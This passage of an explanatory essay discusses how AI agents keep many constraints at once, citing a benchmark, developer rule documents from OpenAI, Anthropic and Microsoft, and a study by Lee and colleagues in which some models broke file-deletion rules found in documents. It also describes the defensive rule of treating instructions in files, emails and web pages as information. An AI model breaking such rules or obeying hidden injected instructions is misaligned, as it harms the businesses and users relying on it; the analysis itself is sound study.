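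The more rules an agent has, the more likely it is to break at least one. If it independently kept each of 20 rules 95% of the time, it would keep all of them in only 36% of runs. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tested agents on written specifications for particular jobs and found a similar gap between meeting individual constraints and meeting all of them. Under lenient scoring, which gives credit for each constraint separately, results ranged from 70.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 85.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. When a run counted only if the agent met every constraint, the same two models scored 12.6% and 40.9%. Even an agent that had learned all of a person's constraints might therefore do better with a short list of those relevant to the current job.

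### Rules that developers set in advance

AI companies publish rules for their models that combine a few general prohibitions with limits for each job. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Businesses that build on a model and their users can't override the highest-ranked rules, which include a ban on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, but they can set their own limits below those rules. Under the *Model Spec*, the agent and the user should agree on a scope for long tasks that covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval.

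Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also has a short list of prohibitions that no instruction can lift. It leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement, within limits that businesses and users can adjust. On long jobs, it advises Claude to avoid needless delays by making its choices clear and reversible. It also advises special caution just before a destructive action, because that is when a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the wait. This is informal value-of-information reasoning. It would lead the office agent to clear the cache without asking but check before deleting the folder.

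Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, deals most directly with the conflict that Lee and colleagues tested. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

All three companies thus decide a small set of constraints for every task and leave the agent to learn the rest on the job.

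This may be harder because OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to treat instructions inside files, emails and web pages as information, not as commands. This protects users from attackers who hide instructions there, but a business's real rules on deleting files can also reach the agent in a document. A model should respect those rules because the business wants it to, even though the file has no authority of its own. A model that had learned only to give less weight to what it reads in files might well break those rules while following the user's.

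Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and six of their models rarely broke document rules. A simple experiment would be to add a sentence to the user's task saying that the company's written policies are binding, and see whether the gap closes.
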